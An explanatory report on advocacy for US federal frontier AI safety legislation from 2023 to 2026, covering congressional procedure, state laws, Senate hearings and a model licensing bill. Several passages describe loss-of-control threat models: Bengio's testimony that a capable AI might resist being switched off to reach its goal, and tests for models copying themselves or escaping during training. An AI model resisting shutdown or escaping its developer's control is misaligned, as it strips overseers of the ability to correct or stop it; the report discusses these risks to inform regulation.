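# Lobbying the US Congress for AI Safety Legislation: Model Bills, Testimony and the Stalled Federal Law, 2023 to 2026

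## How Congress makes law and what a frontier AI bill can require

Since 2023 a few advocacy organisations have tried to persuade the United States Congress to regulate the companies that build the most capable AI systems. They worry about catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or very large damage, for example from an AI-aided weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. They have drafted bills, met members and staff, supplied witnesses for hearings and backed narrower measures on testing and whistleblowers. By December 2026 Congress had passed no comprehensive law on the subject, although California, New York and Illinois had each enacted one.

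Frontier AI bills concern general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Lawmakers call the most capable of these frontier models, and usually define them by the computing power used in training, the developer's spending or the developer's revenue.

The organisations, safety groups for short, want rather different things:

- The Center for AI Policy was a Washington nonprofit that wrote its own bill for licensing advanced AI.
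- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco.
- Americans for Responsible Innovation is a Washington advocacy group that works on AI's present harms as well as its catastrophic risks.
- Encode is an advocacy group with roots in student activism. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an official bill analysis, lists it among the three sponsors of the state's frontier law.
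- The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, and grades AI companies in a published safety index.
- ControlAI campaigns for governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.
- PauseAI US organises volunteers to demand a halt to the development of the most powerful models.

### From an outside draft to a statute

Anyone can write a bill, but only a member of the House of Representatives or the Senate can introduce one, so a safety group that has drafted its own text (model legislation) needs a sponsor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), sponsors typically take a proposal to nonpartisan attorneys in their chamber, who help put it into legislative language, and may then look for co-sponsors. Some lawmakers first publish a discussion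 draft, a text for comment that has no formal standing. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published one in June 2026, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Once a member introduces a bill, it goes to the committee that handles its subject. In the House, several committees may each handle part of it. Many bills go no further, because committees receive far more than they can consider. The chair, always a member of the majority party, decides which ones get attention. The chair may hold a hearing, where invited witnesses testify and answer questions, but a bill can advance without one. The markup matters more. At this meeting, committee members vote on amendments and then on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. Chairs rarely schedule a markup they expect to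 lose, so a bill that never gets one has usually failed without a recorded vote.

The majority party's leaders largely control which bills reach the House floor. They can use a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires the support of two-thirds of those voting. Or they can have the Rules Committee write specific terms for a bill, which then needs only a simple majority to pass.

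Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where no rule lets a simple majority end debate on a bill. Opponents can therefore keep it from a final vote by prolonging debate or threatening to, which is called a filibuster. To end debate, at least 16 senators sign a motion for cloture, the Senate waits two days of session, and three-fifths of the chamber, normally 60 senators, must vote for the motion. Up to 30 more hours of consideration follow before the final vote, which needs only a majority. Senators can also filibuster the motion to take up the bill, so its supporters may need to find 60 votes twice. Neither party held 60 seats at any time from 2023 to 2026, so any contested AI bill needed support from both.

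The Senate can pass a bill more quickly by unanimous consent, which requires no recorded vote if no senator objects. This suits small, uncontroversial measures, which most AI testing bills try to be. But a single senator can place a "hold" on a bill by telling the leadership that they would object. The leader must then decide whether the bill is worth several days of floor time, and nearly always decides that a minor bill is not.

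Lawmakers who cannot pass a bill on its own often try to attach it to one that will pass anyway, usually the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress has enacted every year for decades. This is easier in the Senate, where amendments mostly need not concern the same subject as the bill they amend, than in the House, where they normally must. Sponsors of AI measures of all kinds compete to have them included in the defence act. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported one such attempt in September 2026.

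Both chambers must approve identical text, which they reach by trading amendments or through a conference committee of members from each chamber. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber and rarely succeeds, so the president's opposition can stop a bill without a veto. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress therefore typically has to accommodate the president's position earlier in the process.

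A bill must become law within the two-year Congress in which it is introduced. Otherwise it lapses, however far it has got, and a sponsor who wants to try again must reintroduce the text under a new number and go back to committee. The Congress that opened in January 2025 ends on 3 January 2027. The weeks between the November 2026 election and that date are the lame-duck session, when leaders pass whatever they can agree on.

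### The tools a bill can use

Frontier AI bills use a fairly small set of legal tools. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared six state bills with European rules, an international set of company commitments and a proposal by the AI developer Anthropic. All nine called for a published safety framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Most of the more demanding proposals had failed.

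Licensing, which some bills call permitting, is the most demanding requirement. A developer needs government permission before it trains or releases a model. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, advocated it in 2023. Licensing bills tend to leave open what evidence should earn a licence and whether any agency has the staff to judge it. Registration can look similar on paper but is much weaker. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, but the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact people, and no official decides whether the model is safe.

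Mandatory evaluation requires a developer to let the government or an independent evaluator test a model for dangerous capabilities. Unless the bill also attaches a consequence to a bad result, the developer can still release the model. Federal testing is voluntary so far. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release.

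A published safety framework sets out how a developer will identify catastrophic risks and what it will do about them. The law then requires the developer to follow it. This avoids writing technical standards into a statute, where they would soon be out of date, but it lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

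Incident reporting rules require a developer to tell the authorities when something has gone badly wrong. Which events they cover depends largely on how the law defines an incident. Under the California law, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model, this provision would not require the developer to report it until someone was hurt as a result.

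Whistleblower protection forbids companies from punishing or silencing employees who report danger or lawbreaking. It places little burden on developers and gives regulators information they could hardly get otherwise, though officials who receive a report don't have to act on it. Coverage also varies. California's frontier law protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, while other employees rely on the state's general whistleblower statute.

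Liability rules determine who pays after harm occurs. A bill can impose a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and leave courts to decide what was reasonable, perhaps years later. Liability provisions can also protect developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced that February and separate from the state's frontier law, would shield a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

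Emergency power lets the government block a model's release or order a developer to stop running it. The open questions are how much proof officials need, how fast a court can review the order, and how useful the order is once copies of the model are already circulating. California's earlier frontier bill, SB 1047, would instead have required developers to keep the ability to shut down their own models, and this "kill switch" was among its most disputed provisions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and CSIS found no such clause in the later bills from California, New York, Illinois or Michigan. The idea of government power over releases nonetheless returned in Washington. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft by Senate negotiators that combined this power with a duty of care.

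Each of these tools also needs a rule about whom it covers. Many bills use the same threshold, 10^26 computing operations in training, but the question is less settled than that suggests. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above the threshold in May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. That count is doubtful, because stronger models were already out by then. Outsiders usually have to estimate training compute, and a threshold that only the developer can check is a weak basis for a law.

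### The three state laws

California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same wording. Their main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model above the 10^26 line and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Such a company must publish a safety framework and follow it, issue a report on risks and testing with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction,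 an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or loss of control. None of the three states requires a licence. The state attorney general enforces the main duties, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2 per cent of a large frontier developer's annual revenue.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025; final version 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
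| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Disclosure statement | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine for a repeat violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

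The New York dates come from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the Illinois dates from Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois audit is the main novelty, but its scope is limited. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act and examines its internal controls, but is not required to test the model.

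### Preemption and the federal floor

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can displace state laws on a subject, which is called preemption. It can instead set a federal floor, a minimum standard that leaves states free to be stricter.

Suppose a state requires developers to report serious incidents within three days and to hire an outside auditor every year. Congress then passes a law that allows fifteen days and requires no audit. If the federal law is a floor, developers must still report within three days, which satisfies both laws, and hire the auditor. If the federal law preempts the state law, developers can wait until day fifteen and cancel the audit, and the state's residents have less protection than they had before Congress acted.

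Developers argue for preemption on the grounds that one national rule is cheaper to follow than many state rules with different deadlines and forms. Congress could preempt the states and still require more than any of them does. But preemption would also stop states from responding when a new danger appears, which is a lot to give up if Congress itself acts slowly. Much therefore depends on a bill's wording, such as whether it displaces only state rules on catastrophic risk or every state law that touches AI, and for how long. The Obernolte-Trahan draft, for instance, proposed three years. Disagreement over these terms is one reason no federal law has passed.

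The states have used the same device. California's law overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on frontier developers' catastrophic risks, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. All three laws let the state accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. Illinois can do so only if the federal rule also requires independent audits equivalent to its own. A federal law without audits would not qualify, so Congress would have to preempt the Illinois audit requirement to remove it.

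## The first hearings and the call for licensing, 2023

Congress started with licensing, the most demanding option, partly because a company asked for it. On 16 May 2023, less than six months after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful AI models.

The subcommittee handles privacy, technology and the law for the Senate Judiciary Committee. Its chair, Democrat Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, had both been state attorneys general. Both thought Congress had failed badly on social media, and that failure came up repeatedly in their hearings on AI.

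### The hearing of 16 May

Blumenthal opened the hearing with a recording in which a software clone of his voice read remarks that ChatGPT had written. Much of the next three hours went to elections, jobs, copyright and children, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

Catastrophic risk came up indirectly. Blumenthal read out an old statement of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman talked about jobs in his reply. Another witness, Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear. Altman then said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", but he didn't say how.

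Altman was more specific when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms. He wanted a new agency to license any AI effort above a certain level of capability, with the power to take the licence away. Before release, models would have to pass tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to copy themselves and escape onto other computers. Independent experts would check the results.

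Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, said she could not picture a licensing scheme for something so vast. Altman replied that he meant it for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and not for the models of the day. Asked where the line should fall, he said that training compute was the easiest measure but that he would prefer capabilities, such as being able to manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. The three state laws later used training compute.

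Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longstanding critic of the technology, also wanted an agency, but mostly because he worried about unreliable products already in use. One chatbot had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a nonexistent newspaper article. He wanted the agency to work like the Food and Drug Administration. A developer would have to show that a product's benefits outweighed its harms before offering it to, say, 100 million people. Outside scientists would review the case, and the agency could recall the product after its release. Marcus guessed loosely that AGI might be 50 years away, but progress since then makes that estimate look much too long.

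Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, resisted and asked instead for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. The riskiest uses would face the strictest rules. When Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether there should be an agency, she said "I don't think so" and pointed to existing regulators. She accepted that some AI tools might need a licence. Later, when Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, questioned her, she agreed that she could envision the need for a specialised agency.

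IBM's approach works fairly well for a system that screens job applicants, because someone has chosen that use and can assess it. It works much less well for a general-purpose model, because the developer doesn't choose what users ask for. Hirono noted that the same tool could write a joke or help with election fraud. Users could also ask it for help with weapons.

Graham and Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, both backed an agency. Hawley was doubtful because he thought agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate. He proposed a new federal right to sue AI companies instead. Altman seemed puzzled and asked whether people couldn't sue already. Marcus objected that litigation can take a decade or more. Hawley replied that Congress was hardly quicker and that the threat of a $100 billion lawsuit was a powerful tool. His point about lawsuits is fair for ordinary harms but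 weaker for catastrophes, because the damage could exceed anything the company could pay, and a company that expects to go bankrupt either way has less reason to spend money on prevention.

Hawley also asked about an open letter, organised by the Future of Life Institute, that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Marcus had signed it but said he took it "spiritually, not literally". Altman preferred safety standards to a fixed-length pause, and said OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months. Booker thought a pause would not happen because nobody could enforce one. The institute had also sent the subcommittee a memorandum, which Blumenthal put in the record.

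### The hearing of 25 July

Ten weeks later the subcommittee heard three witnesses who all considered catastrophic risk a serious possibility. Seven AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House the previous Friday. Blumenthal welcomed the commitments but called them unspecific and unenforceable, and said he had concluded that some kind of regulatory agency was needed.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, concentrated on biological weapons. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) explained that some steps in causing harm with biology require expertise that cannot be found on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to study whether AI could supply that expertise, and found that models could fill in some of the difficult steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, Amodei saw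 a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years unless developers put safeguards in place.

The extrapolation rested on growth in the inputs to training. By Amodei's figures, the number of chips used was rising two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these rates give roughly a six- to twentyfold increase a year, but they don't show when a particular skill will appear. The evidence for the biological part was the unpublished study, which Amodei described only in outline while offering senators private briefings. Senators had to take much of it on trust from a company with a commercial interest in how Congress regulated its field.

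The forecast has still held up fairly well. At the hearing, Amodei said 2025 and 2026 were the years to prepare for. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. This falls short of filling in every missing piece, but it is the kind of change he predicted. He forecast only a capability, so the absence of an attack would not prove him wrong.

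Amodei asked for security along the AI supply chain, from chip-making equipment to the models on companies' servers, and for mandatory safety tests during training and before release. He also asked for funding for research on testing. In his written testimony, he conceded that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this "may be a necessary outcome".

Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, was more concerned with loss of control. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he compared giving an AI system a goal to writing a contract. Nobody can list every circumstance in a contract, so the other party can follow its wording while defeating its purpose. A capable system might likewise pursue its goal in a way its designers never wanted. It might also resist being turned off, because it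 could not then achieve the goal. Designers usually find such loopholes only after something has gone wrong, which is tolerable with a weak system but may not be with one that outperforms people.

Bengio had once expected human-level AI to take between a few decades and a century. By 2023 he thought it could take anywhere from a few years to a couple of decades. He was especially worried that it might arrive within five years, by 2028, because governments would need longer to prepare. He wanted licences for people and organisations, independent audits and a ban on powerful systems that are "not convincingly safe". Because some people would ignore any rules, he also proposed nonprofit laboratories to develop defences against rogue AI. Several allied countries would run them, in case one ceased to be a democracy. He told the senators that good regulation might cut the chance of a rogue AI appearing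 by a factor of 100, but this is best read as a guess because he didn't show how he had calculated it.

The third witness was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He mainly argued that nobody understands how large language models work internally. The models learn by imitating human writing, and people write to persuade, sell or win office, so the models may pick up similar goals without anyone being able to tell. Strong performance is little reassurance. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, described programs for the board game Go that were rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player, yet an average player could beat them with an unusual but legal style of play.

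Russell supported licensing and a national agency, but his main proposal was that the government recall any system that did something on a list of unacceptable behaviours, such as helping terrorists build biological weapons. The developer could not return the system to the market without showing that it would never do so again. A system that broke into other computers or copied itself would trigger a compulsory kill switch. Russell put investment in AGI start-ups at about $10 billion a month, far more than any public agency could spend. To avoid a recall, companies would have to spend some of that money on understanding their systems.

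All three wanted binding rules and agreed that AI companies should have to report serious failures. The second transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024), shows that they differed over who should be in charge. Bengio and Russell wanted a single agency, Bengio partly so that the United States would speak to other countries with one voice. Amodei had suggested the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, in his written testimony. At the hearing he said he would accept a new agency or an existing one if it acted quickly.

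The harder disagreement was over what should count as evidence of safety. Amodei proposed testing models and improving the tests over time, but he admitted that developers could not easily find everything a model might do wrong without first releasing it widely. He warned that regulation would become a rubber stamp if nobody could measure the danger. Russell leaned towards mathematical guarantees, and compared AI with nuclear power, where the tolerated frequency of a major core accident had fallen from one in 10,000 years to one in 10 million. No large language model could have met a standard like that in 2023. An agency that adopted Russell's test would probably have had to refuse every application, while Amodei's approach would have let it approve models using tests that he himself considered immature. Congress would have had to choose between the two in a licensing law, or leave the choice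 to the agency.

Safety groups were pleased with the hearing. In *US Senate Hearing 'Oversight of AI'* (Aguirre, 2023), the Future of Life Institute urged Congress to regulate immediately and offered five principles for oversight. In *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), the Center for AI Policy praised the witnesses and senators for their substantive discussion of existential risk, the risk of a threat to humanity as a whole.

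### Would licensing protect the largest companies?

An industry leader who asks for regulation invites suspicion that he wants to keep competitors out. Getting a licence takes money and time that a large company can spare but a start-up may not have. The incumbents also employ the experts an inexperienced agency would need to consult, so they could end up shaping the tests their rivals have to pass.

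Marcus warned in May of rules that achieve little except to "keep out the little players". Altman responded by proposing a threshold, so that the regulatory pressure would fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, while start-ups, researchers and open-source developers worked under lighter rules. He also saw some benefit in having only a few companies at the frontier, since the government would have fewer to watch.

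The threshold would protect small developers that intend to stay small. It would give less protection to a company trying to catch up with OpenAI, which would need a licence just as it became a serious competitor. The fees might not matter much to a company that could afford the training run, which Bengio put at around $100 million, but delays and an official's discretion to refuse a licence could matter a great deal. Blumenthal argued in July that private lawsuits would be a check on an agency that grew too close to the industry. They might be, but they would not help a start-up waiting for its licence.

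Open models were a harder case. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can run or modify the models. This helps researchers and gives smaller companies an alternative to buying access from OpenAI or Google. But as Amodei explained, a company can monitor how people use its model, cut off a user or change what the model will do only while it keeps the weights private.

The July witnesses worried about the open release of large models, but did not want to ban open source in general. Amodei thought that the open models released so far posed relatively limited risks and that small and medium-sized ones could remain open. He worried about the largest future models, and wanted advocates of releasing them to show how safeguards could survive release. Bengio wanted governments to stop companies releasing more large pretrained models, because a bad actor could adapt one cheaply. Russell compared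 such a release to selling enriched uranium in supermarkets with a warning label, and thought the model's supplier should bear some of the liability.

These replies don't remove the conflict. If a licence requires a developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, no developer can publish the weights of a model that needs a licence. Supporters of licensing could defend this as a loss worth accepting for safety, but they could not also promise that open development at the frontier would continue unaffected. Nobody on the July panel spoke for the companies that publish their models' weights. Meta's absence was the most obvious, because Blumenthal and Hawley had already written to it about LLaMA, whose first version had leaked.

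### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

In early September the two senators published a one-page outline for a law. Most accounts date it to 8 September 2023, though AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, gives the 7th. It combined Blumenthal's agency with Hawley's lawsuits. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, divided it into five pillars:

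- An independent oversight body would license developers and could audit them. According to DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or "high risk" AI models* (2023), the requirement covered "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" and models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition.
- Companies would be legally accountable for harms such as privacy breaches and civil rights violations. The oversight body could take action against them and so could private individuals. Crowell's *Oversight of AI*, a law firm's summary, adds that Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, would not apply to AI. The senators had already introduced a separate bill on that point.
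- Export controls, sanctions and other restrictions would keep advanced AI technology from adversary nations.
- Companies would have to be more transparent. In July Blumenthal had listed what he wanted under this heading: watermarks and labels on AI-generated content, disclosure when AI is in use, information about models' limits, and access to data for researchers.
- Consumers would get new protections, with particular attention to children.

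The framework gave supporters of regulation something that both parties could sign, but it was still far from a bill, and even its central term was unsettled. Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023) described companies as having to register with the oversight body, while other summaries said they would need a licence. If the senators meant a licence, the agency would need grounds for refusing one, an appeals process and probably a deadline.

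GPT-4 was a clear enough example in September 2023 but would have made a poor legal threshold. Developers have since matched it with far smaller and cheaper models, so a law that used it as the benchmark would now cover many companies far from the frontier. Facial recognition raises different problems, mainly privacy and wrongful arrest, and the tests for it would have little in common with tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. CSET observed that licensing developers properly would first require defining the key elements of licensing.

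The outline also left open how much evidence of safety developers would need, whether they had to apply before training or only before release, what would happen to open models and state laws, and what the agency would cost. Blumenthal had raised the need for funding in May, when he said that Congress could create ten new agencies, but that companies would "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise.

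The subcommittee held another hearing on 12 September, listed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Senate Hearing 118-154*. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of the year, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. None appeared, and the frontier bill he and Hawley introduced in September 2025 centred on compulsory evaluation.

### Schumer's closed forums

Meanwhile, Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who then led the Senate majority, was working separately with the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and the Democrat Martin Heinrich. They held nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023. At each one, company executives, researchers, unions and civil society groups discussed a set theme with senators behind closed doors. Participants' written statements are public, but the forums, unlike the Judiciary hearings, have no transcript, so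 outsiders cannot check who pressed whom or what anyone conceded.

Hawley and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected to the secrecy and to the prominence of technology executives, who at the first forum included Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. These executives had billions of dollars at stake in the rules under discussion, though people may speak more frankly without cameras, as defenders of such meetings usually argue.

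One of the last sessions, on 6 December, was titled "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Alignment means getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. Bengio took part, and in his *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) he recalled that the most advanced model of 2019, GPT-2, could not reliably count to ten. Another participant was Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that worked on the technical problem of making smarter-than-human AI safe. In *Written statement*, Bourgon (2023) thanked the four senators for the chance to discuss the transition to a world with such systems. The forums led to a policy roadmap in May 2024. By then, neither Schumer's group nor Blumenthal and Hawley had introduced a licensing bill.

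## The Center for AI Policy's model bill, 2024 and 2025

The Center for AI Policy wrote a complete AI licensing bill while senators were still discussing licensing in outline. The group announced the bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, on 9 April 2024 in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). No safety group has written a fuller bill on frontier AI. The bill had no sponsor in Congress, and the group invited congressional offices to use all or part of it.

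The draft had been online since 11 March. That day, the Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) linked it to a 284-page action plan by Gladstone AI, a small company that had studied the risks of advanced AI for the State Department. The bill corresponded to the plan's fourth "line of effort", on legislation. The center praised the plan but said it did not necessarily agree with all of it.

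Few people who argued about the bill in public seem to have read much of it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, went through the text section by section in *RTFB*. He favours strict rules for frontier AI and relied on Google's Gemini model for some sections he had skipped, but he quotes several of the most disputed clauses in full, so readers can judge those for themselves.

### The agency and the four tiers

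The bill would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The president would appoint its head, subject to Senate confirmation. Senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier developer in the previous three years, and they could not lobby for three years after leaving. These rules would make it harder for the industry to control its regulator, which Hawley had worried about in 2023, but they would also exclude many of the people who know most about frontier models. The agency could hire faster than usual and pay 150 per cent of base pay in many posts, but AI companies would still pay far more.

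The agency would sort AI systems into four tiers:

- **Low concern.** At first, this means any system that used fewer than 10^24 computing operations in its final training run. Its developer has no duties.
- **Medium concern.** These systems used at least 10^24 operations but don't meet the test for a higher tier. The developer registers a training plan in advance and tests the system every month.
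- **High concern.** These systems have at least one capability that could pose a major security risk, or are at or very near the frontier of AI development. They need permits.
- **Extremely high concern.** The bill leaves the definition to the agency, which has 12 months from enactment to write it and 30 months to set the conditions for deployment.

The 10^24 threshold is a hundred times lower than the one California, New York and Illinois later adopted. Nine days after the announcement, Meta published a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so this model used about 6 × 10^24 operations and would have been at least medium-concern. Mowshowitz thought the threshold was too low, but the duties at this level are fairly light, and the government would have learned from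 registrations who was training what.

The step up to high concern matters more. If a medium-concern system scored 80 per cent on any listed benchmark, its developer would have to stop training and report to the agency. This is a sensible way to catch a model that turns out stronger than planned. But the original list would have become outdated as quickly as the GPT-4 benchmark in the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, because even small, cheap models now do very well on most tests from early 2024. The bill required the agency to review its thresholds every year and correct any that were inadequate, but didn't mention thresholds that had become unnecessary.

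### How an application succeeds or fails

A high-concern system would need separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the weights and deployment. Each permit would cover one cluster of machines or one version of a model, and a substantial change would require another application. A grandfather clause would exempt systems that already existed when the law took effect.

The agency would randomly assign three officials, whom the bill calls AI Judges, to review each application with help from private technical evaluators. The judges would have 60 days to approve the application, reject it, ask for revisions, or attach conditions such as outside audits, attempts to break into the system, limits on computing power, or insurance. A company that lost could go to an appeals board, which could consider the case afresh, and then to court.

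The grounds for refusal are much less clear than the procedure. The bill lists what the panel should score and leaves the agency to decide what score is good enough. Some factors concern the applicant more than the model, including the applicant's reputation, resources and "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities". A company that has already trained several frontier models can demonstrate this ability, but a newcomer can't. This factor may well be relevant to safety, but it would strengthen incumbents' advantage, which Marcus had warned the Senate about.

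Mowshowitz objected that a company could follow every published rule and still be denied a permit because officials disliked it or its owner. He also acknowledged that if permits are automatic for anyone who meets the written requirements, those requirements have to be strict enough to stop a developer that is deliberately looking for gaps, and careful developers then bear the same burden. He proposed turning more of the scoring factors into firm requirements. That seems right, at least for security, because an agency can specify how a company must protect its weights from theft much more easily than it can specify what counts as a safe model.

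He also thought the appeals process was backwards, because it gave companies several chances to overturn a refusal when approving a dangerous model would be the worse mistake. Jules Robins, who read the bill at his invitation, noticed that it partly addressed this by giving a second official inside the agency legal standing to challenge its head for not being cautious enough.

### Hardware, liability and emergency powers

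The agency would also track high-performance AI chips. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute and the bill's most persistent critic, said in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* that anyone who bought, sold, gave away or transported even one covered chip without the right form would commit a crime. Tracking chips makes sense if training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them in one place. But a registry of individual chips would mostly collect paperwork about people who could never train such a model, unless the agency defined the covered hardware narrowly. Robins worried instead that developers might learn to train large models on many scattered computers and avoid the registry.

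The bill's liability rules were close to the strictest available. Developers would owe a duty of care and face strict liability, so a victim would not have to prove negligence. If several companies were responsible, a victim could collect the full sum from any one of them. Private individuals and the government could sue, and courts could award punitive damages. A developer could not argue in its defense that the model was open source or that nobody could have foreseen its misalignment, though there was an exception for genuine errors. Mowshowitz supported liability in principle but suspected that this version went too far.

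The bill would make some violations crimes. Training a model after the agency had refused a permit, lying on an application or defying an emergency order could bring 10 to 25 years in prison. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit would be only a misdemeanour, punishable by six months to a year. As Mowshowitz noticed, a developer that expected a refusal would therefore risk less by never applying.

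In an emergency, the president could suspend permits, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware or halt frontier AI work across the country. The emergency could last up to a year unless Congress extended it. The agency's head could also act alone for a shorter time. Mowshowitz disliked emergency powers but asked what else a president should do about a model about to cause a catastrophe, since Congress was unlikely to pass a law in time. That argument supports a power to stop a particular model quickly, but it is a weaker case for a general moratorium of up to a year, because Congress can act within a year if the danger is obvious.

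### A frontier model and a weather model

Suppose a developer plans a general-purpose model, Heron, that it expects to outperform every model on the market. The developer needs permits from the start, because such a model is at the frontier by definition.

The developer first applies to use a particular cluster of chips. It explains how it will keep out hackers and thieves and check the identity of any customers who use the cluster. To enlarge the cluster substantially, it must apply again.

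The training application calls for more information. The developer states the most capable model it intends to build and why building it would be safe, sets a limit on computing power, and predicts how Heron's abilities will develop. The developer also explains how it will prevent Heron from escaping during training. Halfway through the run, Heron proves far better at breaking into computers than the developer predicted. The application should already contain a plan for such a surprise, which could include stopping the run and informing the government.

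The developer needs a third permit to keep the finished weights and a fourth to release the model. To get the release permit, it must offer evidence that Heron is "robustly aligned" under plausible conditions. The panel also considers whether the developer can trace misuse and shut Heron down, and whether Heron could help with biological weapons or hacking, speed up AI research, or copy itself. If the panel approves Heron for 500 hospitals and the developer then wants to sell it to the public, the developer must apply again because the users would change.

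Four consecutive 60-day reviews would take 240 days, not counting appeals or revisions. The developer could probably file some applications together, but it could not complete the last one until it knew what Heron could do. Frontier developers release new models several times a year, so the delay would be expensive. They could also spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training and then be refused permission to release. Any licensing law carries that risk if officials can actually refuse, but clearer criteria would let a developer judge the risk before spending the money.

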